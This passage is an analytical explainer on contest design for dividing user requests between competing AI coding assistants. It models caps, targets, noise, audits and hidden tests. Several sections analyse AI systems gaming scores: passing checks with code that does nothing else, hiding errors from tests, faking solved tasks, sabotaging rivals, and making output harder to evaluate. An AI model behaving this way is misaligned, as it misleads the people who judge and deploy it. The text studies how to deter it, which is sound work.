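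In the noiseless two-agent example, winner-take-all drew a mean effort of 0.94, because agents had to be unpredictable. With a cap at 1, if both agents make an effort of exactly 1, each gets half the resource and bears a cost of 0.5. Working harder would raise an agent's cost without increasing its share, and working less would lose it the whole share. Both therefore make a steady effort of 1, which is the most that any rule can draw on average from two equal agents. This leaves them no profit, so a careful company would set the cap slightly lower, for example at 0.95, where each agent keeps about 0.05.

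Letina and colleagues give two conditions that are enough to make a contest optimal for a principal who wants high total effort. There are *n* equal agents and *n* − 1 equal prizes, each worth *u* to its winner. Let *e*\* be the effort at which an agent's cost equals its average winnings, and let *P*(*e*) be an agent's chance of a prize when it makes an effort of *e* and all the others make *e*\*. The conditions are:

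1. At the intended effort, everyone has the same chance of a prize: *P*(*e*\*) = (*n* − 1)/*n*.
2. No other effort earns a profit: *P*(*e*) ≤ *c*(*e*)/*u* for every *e* other than *e*\*, where *c*(*e*) is the cost.

With two agents and a resource worth 1, the conditions become *P*(1) = 1/2 and *P*(*e*) ≤ *e*²/2. Winner-take-all violates the second condition just above *e* = 1, where a tiny increase in effort raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. Division in proportion to effort violates it below *e* = 1, because an agent that makes half its rival's effort still gets a third of the resource, at an effort cost of only 0.125.

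A cap is one way to satisfy both conditions, but a smooth rule can do it too. If A and B make efforts *a* and *b*, the company can give A a share of

*a*⁴/(*a*⁴ + *b*⁴).

When B's effort is 1, the second condition requires *a*⁴/(*a*⁴ + 1) ≤ *a*²/2, which rearranges to (1 − *a*²)² ≥ 0 and is always true. The fourth power comes from squaring the cost, *e*²/2. Letina and colleagues show that the right power of the cost is 2 with two agents and 2.4 with three, and keeps rising as the number of agents grows. In very large contests, the smooth rule comes close to ranking without a cap.

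A developer who wants both systems to improve would keep the cap. A buyer would not, because the winner's effort averaged 1.13 without the cap, while the assistants handling the buyer's requests under the cap would make an effort of 1. The buyer could do even better by setting a target just under 1.41 and promising A all its requests for reaching it. A would reach the target and B would make no effort, but this works only if the score is almost exact.

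A cap still works with a little noise. If luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, the company can set the cap at 0.75. An agent that makes an effort of 1 will reach it even with the worst luck. An agent that works less might miss it, and that risk is just large enough to keep effort at 1. Letina and colleagues show that this argument can fail when luck is spread uniformly over a wider range.

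Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, finds a similar dividing line in contests with very many agents, such as applications for research grants. If scores are precise enough, the principal gets the most total effort by setting a threshold and choosing winners by lottery from everyone who passes. If scores are noisier, the principal should give the prizes to the best performers. The British Academy has used such lotteries for some grants, and its reason was that reviewers cannot rank good proposals reliably. In this model, however, the case for a lottery is stronger when scores are more precise.

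Precise ranking leads some agents to stop trying. Suppose half the agents can win a prize worth 1, effort costs *e*²/2, and scores are exact. If the best half win, competition pushes half the agents to an effort of 1.41 while the others make none, so the average is 0.71. If the prizes are instead allocated by lottery among agents who reach a threshold of 1, everyone makes an effort of 1. When scores are noisy, luck already weakens competition, and adding a lottery would weaken it too much.

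### Four rules on the same noisy test

The company's test belongs to the noisy case. The standard example has two equal agents, an effort cost of *e*²/2, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The efforts below are calculated from that model, not taken from a published comparison.

Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the probability that a standard normal draw is below a given level. If A makes an effort of *e*, the density of its score at *s* is φ(*s* − *e*). When *e* rises slightly, this density changes at the rate (*s* − *e*)φ(*s* − *e*), so scores above *e* become more likely and scores below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from *e*. It follows that

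marginal incentive = average of [A's share × (A's score − *e*)].

The last factor is A's luck. In equilibrium the company can predict *e*, so it can infer from a high score only that A was lucky. It should still reward luck, because an agent that worked harder than predicted would also look lucky.

In *Microfounded Contest Design*, Kirkegaard (2020) turns this reasoning into a general rule. He uses each agent's likelihood ratio, which is the proportional change in the probability of the observed score when effort rises slightly. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, that ratio is the score minus the predicted effort. The best rule multiplies each agent's ratio by a constant and gives the resource to the agent with the highest result, but withholds it if every ratio is negative. For two equal agents treated alike, this is winner-take-all with a minimum score equal to their predicted effort.

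The luckier of two agents has average luck of 0.56. Each agent is luckier half the time, so the marginal incentive under winner-take-all is 0.28, as before.

**Winner-take-all with a minimum score.** Let the minimum be *z* above the agents' equilibrium effort. A now gains from effort in two ways, by passing the minimum when B has not and by overtaking B when both are above it. Adding the two gives

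*e* = φ(*z*)Φ(*z*) + 0.28 × (1 − Φ(*z*√2)).

The slope of the right-hand side is −*z*φ(*z*)Φ(*z*), which is zero at *z* = 0, so the best minimum is the predicted effort. At that minimum, the first term is 0.20 and the second is 0.14, so each agent's effort is 0.34. Both agents miss it a quarter of the time.

**A target, with nothing paid if both fail.** Each agent reaches the target with probability *q* = 1 − Φ(*z*), and success is worth 1 − *q*/2, as in the contract with equal division. A little effort raises the chance of success at the rate φ(*z*), so

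*e* = φ(*z*)(1 − *q*/2) = φ(*z*)(1 + Φ(*z*))/2.

This is largest at *z* = 0.24, where *e* = 0.31. The target is then 0.55, each agent reaches it 40% of the time, and both miss it 36% of the time.

If the resource is divided equally when both systems miss the target, reaching it always raises a system's share by half the resource, so effort is *e* = φ(*z*)/2. The highest value of φ is 0.40, so effort cannot exceed 0.20.

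| Rule, with the best level | Effort of each agent | Average share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Target, equal division if both fail | 0.20 | 0 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.28 | 0 |
| Target, nothing if both fail | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Winner-take-all with a minimum score | 0.34 | 0.25 |

No rule can get both agents to make a steady effort above 0.34. Their marginal incentives add up to the average luck of whoever receives the resource. That average is highest when the company gives the resource to the luckier agent, or withholds it if both were unlucky, and it is then 0.68, or 0.34 per agent. Kirkegaard's theorem assumes a condition on the noise that the normal distribution does not meet, but its conclusion holds here because the cost of effort curves upwards faster than the expected share can.

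Ranking draws more effort than a target both when neither rule withholds requests (0.28 against at most 0.20) and when both do (0.34 against 0.31). The target looks better in the middle two rows only because it withholds requests there and the ranking does not. Withholding adds about a fifth to effort under ranking and more than half under a target, so a company that adopts a target but hands out all its requests regardless loses much of the effort the scheme could draw.

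The cap is also a mistake with this much noise. Setting it at the predicted effort lowers effort from 0.28 to 0.24, because the company often ignores score differences that would have rewarded extra work.

Withheld requests still need answers, so they go to an outside system. If an assistant has a quality of 0 before anyone works on it, and effort adds to quality one for one, plain winner-take-all gives users an average quality of 0.28. With the best minimum score, three quarters of requests get a quality of 0.34 and the rest go outside, so users are better off only if the outside system's quality is above about 0.11. If that system's quality is 0, a minimum of about −0.34 still helps slightly, because it raises effort to 0.31 and sends only 7% of requests outside, which brings average quality to 0.29. Kirkegaard leaves out this trade-off because his principal cares about effort, not about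 who gets the resource.

Kirkegaard points out that withholding a prize affects the competitors in the same way as giving it to someone who is not competing. The company could therefore make its threat to withhold believable by signing a standing contract that sends the month's requests to a third system whenever A and B both fall short. The third system should not come from a provider that would otherwise compete, because three equal providers under winner-take-all make a total effort of 0.85, compared with 0.68 from two with a third in reserve. A better reserve is a system that the company runs itself and that would not change in response to the contest.

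### Where to set the level

The best levels above assume that the company knows the agents' costs and the size of the noise. This table shows the effort of each agent when it gets the level wrong:

| Target or minimum score | Target, nothing if both fail | Target, equal division if both fail | Winner-take-all with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
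| 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the target is too low, both agents have little reason to work, because they will pass anyway and can each count on half the requests. They also have little reason to work if it is too high, because a little more effort almost never changes whether they pass. Effort makes the most difference for agents close to the target, which also have the most to gain from inflating their scores.

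A minimum score is safer than a target because setting it too low does little harm. Agents that are sure to pass the minimum still have to beat each other, and effort falls back to 0.28, its level under plain winner-take-all. A company unsure of the right level should therefore choose a minimum score and set it on the low side.

In the company's test of 100 tasks, luck gives scores a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If a neglected assistant would solve 58 tasks on average, the best minimum score is about 60 and the best target for equal division is about 61. At 68, two standard deviations above the neglected assistant's average, effort almost disappears. A test of 400 tasks doubles effort under every rule when the threshold is set at its best level, as it did under winner-take-all, but it also halves the margin for error in setting the threshold. A target five points above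 the assistants' expected score then discourages effort as much as a target ten points above it did with 100 tasks.

When one assistant is better, a minimum score can also make it work harder without sending half the requests to the weaker one, as a full handicap did. When A had a head start of 2, both assistants made an effort of only 0.10. With a minimum of 1.5 for both, A can no longer win by doing nothing, so its effort rises to about 0.30, while B's falls to about 0.06. The company withholds about a fifth of the requests on average, and users are better off if the outside system's quality is at least 0.85, compared with 2.3 for A.

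In the extreme case, which Kirkegaard describes as an heir apparent who gets the promotion unless they plainly fail, the company gives A all the requests if A reaches the level expected of it and otherwise sends them elsewhere. An A without a head start then makes an effort of 0.40, the most that any rule can get from a single agent. B has no reason to work, so total effort is lower than the 0.56 from plain winner-take-all. In a different model of noise, where an agent's score is its best idea out of many, Kirkegaard finds that favouring one agent this way raises its effort at least 47% above what an unbiased contest could get from it. A principal that cares enough about one agent's effort should therefore favour that agent, even if the agents are identical.

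### When the test is unusually hard

So far we have assumed that each assistant's luck is independent of the other's. A *common shock*, such as an unusually hard test set, moves all scores together. It doesn't change the ranking, but it can determine whether either assistant reaches a fixed target.

In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) compare prizes for rank with contracts that pay each agent for its own output. They prove that a common shock does not change effort in a tournament, even if the agents get private hints about the shock before they start work. The principal can also design the best tournament without knowing the shock's distribution. Under individual contracts, agents make no effort once the shock varies widely enough, because output is then too poor a measure of effort for any incentive to be worth its cost.

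They also prove that individual contracts are better when there is no common shock. They observe that being ranked against a rival is like being judged against a random standard, and risk-averse agents need to be paid to bear that extra risk. This part of the result does not carry over to the company's problem, where the agents are indifferent to risk and the resource is fixed. In the table of four rules, comparison with a rival helped even without a common shock.

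The next table adds a normal common shock to the standard example, with the level of each rule chosen again for every size of shock:

| Standard deviation of the common shock | Winner-take-all | Target, nothing if both fail | Winner-take-all with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The target loses its advantage over plain winner-take-all once the shock's standard deviation passes about 0.43. That is about two points out of 100 on the company's test, and a fresh set of coding tasks could easily vary in difficulty by more. The minimum score keeps a small advantage at larger standard deviations, but only if the company lowers the minimum as the standard deviation rises. At a standard deviation of 2, the best minimum is about −3.2, and the company hardly ever withholds anything.

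These figures assume that the providers do not know the shock in advance. If both learn that this month's test is harder by 2, a target of 0.55 has the same effect as one of 2.55, and effort drops from 0.31 to 0.02. If they learn that the test is easier by 2, effort drops to 0.07. Under winner-take-all, effort stays at 0.28 in both cases.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983) make the same point with exam grades in *Prizes and incentives*. A teacher who promises an A for 90 points has to know how hard the test is, while one who grades by percentile can use the same scale for every test. When there are many students, the average score shows how hard the test was, and the teacher can reward each student for doing better than the average. With only two assistants, one beats the average exactly when it beats the other.

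Their model also covers shocks that change how much effort achieves. Suppose new tools make each unit of effort add twice as much to the score, and then three times as much. Under winner-take-all, effort rises from 0.28 to 0.56 and then to 0.85, because each unit of effort does more to beat the rival. With a target fixed at 0.55, effort rises from 0.31 to 0.49 and then stops rising, because the target has become too easy. Competition adjusts automatically, which Nalebuff and Stiglitz regard as one of its main attractions, while a company that uses a fixed target has to keep revising it as the technology improves.

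They report that requiring the winner to lead by a minimum gap can usually improve a contest, but this result could mislead a principal with a fixed resource. Their firm, like Lazear and Rosen's, can raise the prize to make up for paying it less often, which the company cannot do. If the company withholds the requests whenever A and B are within one unit of each other, effort falls from 0.28 to 0.22, because extra work no longer wins requests in the closest contests. Withholding them when both scores are poor does raise effort.

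The company can keep a target and still remove most of a large common shock. It can run an old, unchanged system on the same tasks every month and require A and B to beat its score by a fixed margin. The difficulty of the tasks then cancels out. The old system's luck still raises or lowers the target for both assistants together, so it acts as a smaller common shock. If that luck has the same standard deviation as each assistant's, the row for a shock of 1 applies however much the tasks vary, and effort is 0.21 under the target and 0.30 under winner-take-all with a minimum.

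## What happens when the score can be raised without useful work?

A ranking, a target and a minimum score all reward whatever raises a score, and a provider can raise its assistant's score without making the assistant better at fixing bugs. It might train the assistant on tasks that resemble the company's test, or let it write code that passes the test's checks and does nothing else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), with examples including a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Preparing pupils for the test takes time away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure, so a stronger reward for scores can leave pupils worse taught. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, an employer may do best to reward measurable work only weakly,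 or pay a fixed wage.

### Useful effort and gaming

To add gaming to the basic model, split what an agent does into useful effort *a*, which raises both quality and the score, and gaming *g*, which raises only the score:

*s* = *a* + *g* + noise.

(The letter *g* stood for a density earlier.) Useful effort costs *a*²/2 and gaming costs *kg*²/2, so a small *k* means that gaming is cheap. A point of score brings the same expected share however the agent gets it. If *m* is the marginal incentive, the agent adds useful effort until *a* = *m* and gaming until *kg* = *m*, which gives

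*a* = *m* and *g* = *m*/*k*.

Under winner-take-all with normal noise of standard deviation 1, *m* is still 0.28, because two equal agents game equally and the inflation in their scores cancels. If *k* = 0.5, each agent makes a useful effort of 0.28 and games by 0.56. Under a 70–30 division by rank, useful effort is 0.11 and gaming is 0.23. Winner-take-all produces two and a half times as much of both, in the same ratio.

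If gaming only wastes the providers' money, the company still prefers the fiercer contest. But gaming can also harm users, for instance when an assistant learns to hide errors that a test would catch. Suppose each unit of gaming does harm *h*. What the company gets from each agent is then

*a* − *hg* = *m*(1 − *h*/*k*).

When *h* is greater than *k*, this is negative, and increasing *m* makes it worse. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.6, it is −0.06 under winner-take-all, −0.02 under the 70–30 division, and zero if the company ignores the scores and sends half the requests to each assistant. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models trained to win over audiences also made more misleading claims, which suggests that such harm is a practical concern.

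Gaming also changes who wins if one provider is better at it or more willing to do it. Suppose A never games and B can game easily, with *k* = 0.25. Both make a useful effort of 0.23, but B games by 0.92 and wins 74% of the requests. The assistants are equally good, so users lose nothing this month unless the gaming itself does harm. But a provider in A's position has a strong reason to start gaming.

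### Work that the test leaves out

In this model gaming doesn't take anything away from useful effort, because the two costs simply add up. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher has only so many hours. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply that version of the argument to AI systems. (Reward hacking is the usual name in AI research for gaming by a trained system.)

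Their main result rests on four assumptions: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and it has a fixed amount of effort to divide. The system acts as if it gives each dimension a weight. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, the weight is

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where *w* is how much the principal values that dimension, *r* is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's goals that it has taken on as its own. For a dimension outside the evaluation, only (1 − λ)*w* remains. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than the principal would want, as long as the best division gives each dimension at least some effort.

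Suppose the principal equally values whether code works and whether people can maintain it. The quality of each is the square root of the effort it receives, and total effort is 1. The principal would want half the effort on each, for a total quality of 1.41. If the test covers only whether the code works, with *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system splits its effort 80–20 and total quality falls to 1.34. If *r* triples, the split becomes 94–6 and total quality falls to 1.21. Wang and Huang model one agent and no contest, but a fiercer contest would act like a larger *r* because it raises the reward for each point of score. In this example, a fiercer contest would therefore lower total quality even without cheating.

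The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the assumed weights already favour whatever the evaluation covers. The paper's distortion index is more practical. It divides the system's weight on a dimension by the principal's, and a developer can often compute it in advance by examining its own reward model. According to Wang and Huang, measured dimensions with an index above 1 will receive too much effort. That holds with two dimensions but can fail with three. Suppose the principal values three dimensions equally, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation rewards the first at 1.2, the second at 5 and the third not at all. The first has an index of 1.1 but receives only 12% of the effort instead of the ideal one-third, because 86% goes to the second. The index is safer for finding the most and least favoured dimensions than for forecasting the effort on each one.

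Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will spend effort making their output harder to evaluate once further work on measured quality brings too little benefit. They give a partial argument for this but do not prove it.

### Gaming under a ranking and under a target

If every provider inflates its score by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, but more of them pass a fixed target. In the next table, the target stays at 0.55, the best level without gaming, and neither agent receives anything if both miss it.

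| Cost of gaming | Useful effort, winner-take-all | Useful effort, target | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for any gaming | 0.28 | 0.31 | 40% |
| *k* = 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 52% |
| *k* = 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 71% |

Gaming has the same effect as an unusually easy test. In the last row, the target has become too low to motivate much useful effort or gaming, so agents also game less than under winner-take-all (0.88 instead of 1.13). A company could bring useful effort back to 0.31 by raising the target to about 1.79, but it would have to know how much of the scores came from gaming, and gaming would rise to 1.24.

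These agents choose how much to game before they know how luck will affect their score. A provider that can run the test itself, or that sees a preliminary score, can wait and decide then. Suppose A has solved 59 tasks and can fake one more. If the target is 60 and B reaches it half the time, the faked task brings A 750 requests on average. Under winner-take-all, A doesn't know what score it has to beat. If B usually scores about 60, one more task brings A only about 80 requests on average.

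The incentive to game scores that fall just below a target can reduce useful effort. Suppose *k* = 1, the target stays at 0.55, and both agents can game after seeing their scores. An agent that falls short by *x* gives up *x*²/2 in payoff to close the gap, and in equilibrium it does so whenever *x* is below about 1.1, which is five or six tasks on the company's test. About 78% of agents then reach the target, and slightly more than half of those would have missed it without gaming. Useful effort drops to 0.22 because working harder now mostly reduces the amount of gaming an agent needs to do.

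### When agents choose their own luck

An agent can also improve its chances without raising its average score. Suppose A has a head start of 2, so B wins only 8% of the time. If B submits an experimental version whose luck has twice the standard deviation, its chance rises to 19%. A, which is ahead, benefits from less variation. If it could remove its own luck while the standard deviation of B's stayed at 1, B's chance would fall from 8% to 2%. Under a target, the effect of more variation depends on how far above or below the target the agent expects to score. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of passing from 16% to 31% for an agent that expects to miss by 1, but lowers it from 84% to 69% for one that expects to clear the target by 1. A provider can also submit only the best of several versions, a familiar practice on public leaderboards, which lets it keep the lucky scores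 and discard the unlucky ones.

B's gamble makes the contest less predictable, so both agents' useful effort rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. But the average quality users receive falls from 1.95 to about 1.75, because more requests go to the weaker assistant.

In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies a race between two agents who can each make steady progress or try something risky. The agent who is behind takes the risk, however poor the average return, and drops out once it is too far behind. The leader stays with the safe method when the risky one is worse on average. If the risky method is slightly better, the leader switches to it only when the follower is close to giving up, because one more gain might end the race. Liu finds that if the designer can also give the loser a prize, winner-take-all is best only when the budget is small.

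Liu's agents have one risky option each. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let equally able agents choose any gamble they like, provided that it doesn't change their average output and that output can't fall below zero. Two agents under winner-take-all show how this works. Suppose B makes an effort of *x* and gambles so that its output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2*x*. If A produces *y*, it wins with probability *y*/(2*x*). This is a straight line, so A gains nothing from one fair gamble over another, and each unit of A's effort adds 1/(2*x*) to its chance of winning. With a cost of *e*²/2, equal agents therefore choose

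*x* = 1/(2*x*), or *x* = 0.71.

Without gambling, average effort in the noiseless contest was 0.94. When a rival gambles, its output varies more, so a little extra work is less likely to overtake it.

If costs rise ever faster with effort, each of *n* agents chooses effort *x* so that *x* × (marginal cost at *x*) = 1/*n*, however the principal divides the resource among the places above last. With three agents, effort is 0.58 whether there is one prize or two half-prizes. In the noiseless contest without gambling, the figures were 0.71 for one prize and 0.79 for two half-prizes. Sharing had the advantage there because it made efforts vary less. When agents can gamble, they keep their effort steady and vary their luck instead, so sharing no longer has an advantage.

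When each further unit of effort costs less than the last, agents do better by varying their effort than by gambling, and winner-take-all draws strictly more effort. Kim and colleagues prove that winner-take-all also gives the highest average effort when the cost curve changes shape once. An earlier draft, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), stated this result for cost curves of every shape, but the later version leaves it as a conjecture for curves that change shape more than once.

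This is a strong argument for winner-take-all if the principal cares about average output and the gambles do no harm. The draft notes that chosen luck could also stand for self-promotion and other unproductive activity that hides an agent's true effort. If the agents can also game in the earlier sense, then with two agents and *k* = 1, useful effort falls from 0.71 to 0.50 and gaming is also 0.50. These amounts are the same under every division by rank that gives last place nothing. So if gaming does more harm than *k*, winner-take-all is no worse than two half-prizes, but neither is any good. The company could reduce the damage only by giving last place a share too.

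Winner-take-all leads to larger gambles. With three agents and no gaming, average effort is 0.58 whether there is one prize or two half-prizes, but output has a standard deviation of 0.52 with one prize and 0.26 with two. Sharing is therefore better if wide swings in quality hurt users. It is also better if taking risks has a small cost, and Kim and colleagues note that winner-take-all would then draw the least effort of any way of dividing the prize. But the company benefits from the wider spread if a lucky gamble produces a very good assistant. The best of the three outputs averages 1.04 under winner-take-all, while the best two average 0.69 under the half-prizes.

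### Can a fiercer contest reduce gaming?

In the basic model, a more competitive contest raises useful effort and gaming by the same proportion. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, argue that prizes that rise more steeply with rank can get useful work from people who would otherwise only game the measure. They study human contestants who can use AI tools. Each contestant divides their time between creative effort, which is more productive for abler people, and mechanistic effort, such as brute-force tuning, which AI makes more productive for everyone. The principal wants only creative effort but sees only a noisy measure of performance. Contestants compete for prizes by rank and also benefit from the performance itself, for example through reputation.

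The argument depends on gaming having diminishing returns. Suppose the first hour of mechanistic work adds 10 points, the next 9, then 8, 7 and 6, while a weak contestant's first hour of creative work adds 6.5. If the contestant is willing to work for three hours, they will spend all three on mechanistic work, but if a larger prize makes six hours worthwhile, they will spend at least one on creative work. A very able contestant, whose first creative hour might add 12 points, would start with creative work.

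Qiu and colleagues define manipulation as responding to the contest by increasing mechanistic effort without increasing creative effort. They prove that the least able contestants manipulate and the most able do not, and that steeper prizes shrink the group that does. But a contestant leaves that group by adding any creative effort, even if their mechanistic effort also rises. Steeper prizes can therefore increase mechanistic effort while reducing the number of manipulators, which is bad for a principal if that effort does harm.

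The result also compares two sets of prizes only when every gap between consecutive places is at least as large in the steeper set as in the other. With a fixed total, the steeper set must then have a smaller last prize. The result therefore ranks winner-take-all above a 70–30 split between two assistants, but it can't rank one prize against two half-prizes among three, because last place gets nothing in either case. When AI is capable enough, everyone in the model relies entirely on mechanistic effort and performance no longer reveals ability. Larger prizes then lead only to more mechanistic work.

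The researchers looked for the two kinds of effort in 28 competitions held from 2010 to 2021 on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build predictive models. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 code scripts. Contestants whom Kaggle rated as expert coders used more creative techniques than the others and a similar number of mechanistic ones. The paper reports about twice as many creative techniques in one passage and about 50% more in another. The result supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but it doesn't test whether steeper prizes reduce manipulation. The scripts came from the roughly 3% of entries with public code, and Kaggle's ratings depend on how popular a person's shared code is.

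### Harming a rival's score

An agent may try to lower its rival's score instead of raising its own. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that contests between workers reward sabotage as well as effort, and argued that firms should narrow the gap between prizes when workers can easily harm one another. Two AI systems working on the same files could interfere with each other similarly.

If the company always hands out all the requests to two assistants, whatever B loses goes to A. Taking a point off B's score is then worth exactly as much to A as adding a point to its own. Withholding weakens this link, because some of what B loses goes to neither of them. The table gives both incentives for the four rules of the standard example, each with its best level:

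| Rule | Gain from a point on one's own score | Gain from a point off the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Target, equal division if both fail | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Target, nothing if both fail | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Winner-take-all with a minimum score | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The target that assigns no requests when both agents fail gives them the least reason to sabotage each other. An agent that misses the target gains nothing if its rival also fails, and an agent that reaches it gains only the other half of the requests. If sabotage is easy and harmful, this advantage could outweigh the slightly higher effort that a ranking with a minimum score produces.

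### Weaker incentives, audits and hidden tests

In the basic model the first bit of gaming costs a provider almost nothing, so any incentive leads to some gaming. If each faked point costs a fixed amount, a weak enough incentive leads to none. Suppose faking one more solved task costs a provider as much as 20 requests are worth to it. The company could start from 500 requests each and move 20 for every task by which one assistant beats the other, so that scores of 62 and 58 give A 580 requests and B 420. Faking would then never be profitable. But the marginal incentive is only 0.10, compared with 0.28 under winner-take-all, so providers put in less useful effort. If A is better by two standard deviations, or about ten tasks, it gets only 70% of the requests instead of 92%, and the average quality users receive falls from 1.95 to 1.50.

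In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) work out when a flatter allocation of this kind is best. In their model, each agent has a fixed level of merit that only it knows. It can make its merit look higher, but each point of inflation lowers its welfare by the same amount. The principal cares partly about giving the resource to the agents with the most merit and partly about the agents' welfare.

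In one of their examples, merit lies between 0 and 1, an agent of merit θ has more merit than its single rival with probability θ², and inflating the signal by a full point costs as much as the prize is worth. If the higher signal always wins, the chance of winning rises with merit at the rate 2θ. For agents below 0.5, this rate is less than the cost of one prize per point, so they don't inflate. Above 0.5 it is more, and agents have to inflate to stay ahead of those with slightly less merit. An agent of merit 1 is sure to win but spends a quarter of the prize's value on inflation.

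The principal can stop score inflation by letting an agent's chance of winning rise no faster than what the agent loses by inflating its score, but then the agent with less merit sometimes wins. Li and Qiu prove that for any range of merit where agents would otherwise gain from inflation, the best rule either flattens the odds enough to stop it completely or leaves the competition unchanged. In their example, the rule flattens the odds for agents in the middle, and the strongest still compete.

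As more agents compete for one prize, the best rule comes to resemble winner-take-all, but plain winner-take-all remains worse by at least a fixed ratio. The few agents near the top put a lot of effort into beating others who are almost as good, so some randomness among them avoids much of that effort with little loss. When a fixed fraction of many agents can win, the principal should randomise around the cutoff. The company could apply this to the assistant with 59 solved tasks by letting its share rise gradually between, say, 55 and 65, so that no single task is worth faking.

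In Li and Qiu's model, inflating scores doesn't change how the assistants rank, so a company that cared only about getting the most deserving one would have no reason to flatten the odds. The case for flattening is stronger for a developer that trains all the competing systems and pays for their wasted computation itself. It is weaker when the principal also wants useful effort, which Li and Qiu leave out and which a flatter rule reduces.

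Random audits deter gaming directly. Suppose the chance of catching an agent is *r* times the amount it games, and a caught agent forfeits its share. If two agents are equal, each expects half the resource, so a small amount of gaming loses an agent *r*/2 per unit in expectation and gains it *m*. It won't start gaming if *r* is at least 2*m*, which is 0.56 under winner-take-all. On the company's test, that means an 11% chance of detecting each faked task. Gentler contests need less auditing, and under a 70–30 division the required chance is below 5%.

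An agent that expects to lose has little to forfeit if it is caught. If A has a head start of 2, B expects only 8% of the requests, and deterring B takes a detection rate about twelve times as high as deterring A. The company should therefore audit the weaker assistant more often. Audits take skilled staff time and can wrongly disqualify honest providers. If each honest provider is disqualified one month in ten, effort matters only in the months when both survive, so providers reduce their effort from 0.28 to 0.23.

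A hidden test keeps providers from tuning an assistant to particular tasks. In the Kaggle competitions that Qiu and colleagues describe, contestants see their results on one part of the test data, typically 70%, during the competition, but the final ranking uses only the rest. If the company split its 100 tasks this way, the standard deviation of luck in the deciding score would be 1.8 times as large, and effort under winner-take-all would fall from 0.28 to 0.15. If the hidden tasks removed all gaming, the split would be worthwhile when the harm *h* is more than about 0.45 times *k*. The company could avoid the extra noise by using 100 hidden tasks instead of 30, but it would have to write the additional tasks. Hidden tasks don't prevent tricks that work on any task, such as producing code that looks more thorough than it is.

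A broader test becomes harder to build as assistants gain more tools. Wang and Huang point out that the number of pairs of tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and that each pair can fail in its own way. Counting each tool and each pair once, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A company that can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Those percentages overstate the problem if a few combinations account for most of the work, since the company can test those first.

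## What happens when shares are reset every period and the systems can coordinate?

A company that divides its requests among AI systems every month, rather than once, can judge them on several months of scores, so luck matters less. It can also reward good work this month with a larger share next month. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats future deployment and permissions as a way to discipline AI agents whose current behaviour the principal can't fully observe. But agents that are up for the same requests every month can also learn to share them without competing.

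Adding up scores over several months can raise effort a lot. Suppose the company in the standard example adds up four months of scores and gives the winner all the requests for the next four months. The prize is four times as large, while the standard deviation of luck in the total only doubles, so monthly effort under winner-take-all rises from 0.28 to 0.56. This assumes the providers don't see the running totals. If they do, effort in the last month depends on how close the race is, and is 1.13 if they are level and 0.42 if A leads by 2.

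### A rating as a promise

In *Dynamic Business Share Allocation in a Supply Chain with Competing Suppliers*, Li, Zhang and Fine study a manufacturer that divides a fixed order between two identical suppliers in every period. The manufacturer pays each supplier's costs plus a fixed margin per unit. Each supplier privately chooses high or low effort and produces a good or poor result. High effort makes a good result more likely. The manufacturer sets the shares before the suppliers choose their effort, so it can only use later shares to reward the current period's work.

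The best contract could in principle depend on every past result, and that record keeps growing. Li and colleagues replace it with one number for each supplier, its *rating*, which is the expected value of everything the contract promises it from now on:

rating = value of this period's share − cost of this period's effort + δ × (expected next rating).

Here δ is the weight a supplier gives to the next period relative to this one. At the start of each period, the manufacturer announces the current shares and how each combination of results will determine the next ratings.

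A supplier will make high effort only if a good result leads to a sufficiently better rating than a poor one. The gap must be at least

(extra cost of high effort) / (δ × increase in the chance of a good result).

In the paper's numerical example, high effort reduces a supplier's payoff by 0.3 and low effort doesn't reduce it. The chance of a good result is 70% with high effort and 30% with low effort, and δ is 0.9. The gap between a supplier's next rating after a good result and after a poor one must therefore be 0.3/(0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.83. If the supplier chooses high effort, a good result puts its next rating 0.25 above the expected level and a poor result puts it 0.58 below, averaging over the other supplier's results. The rise is smaller than the fall because good results are more common.

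### Why a comfortable share motivates

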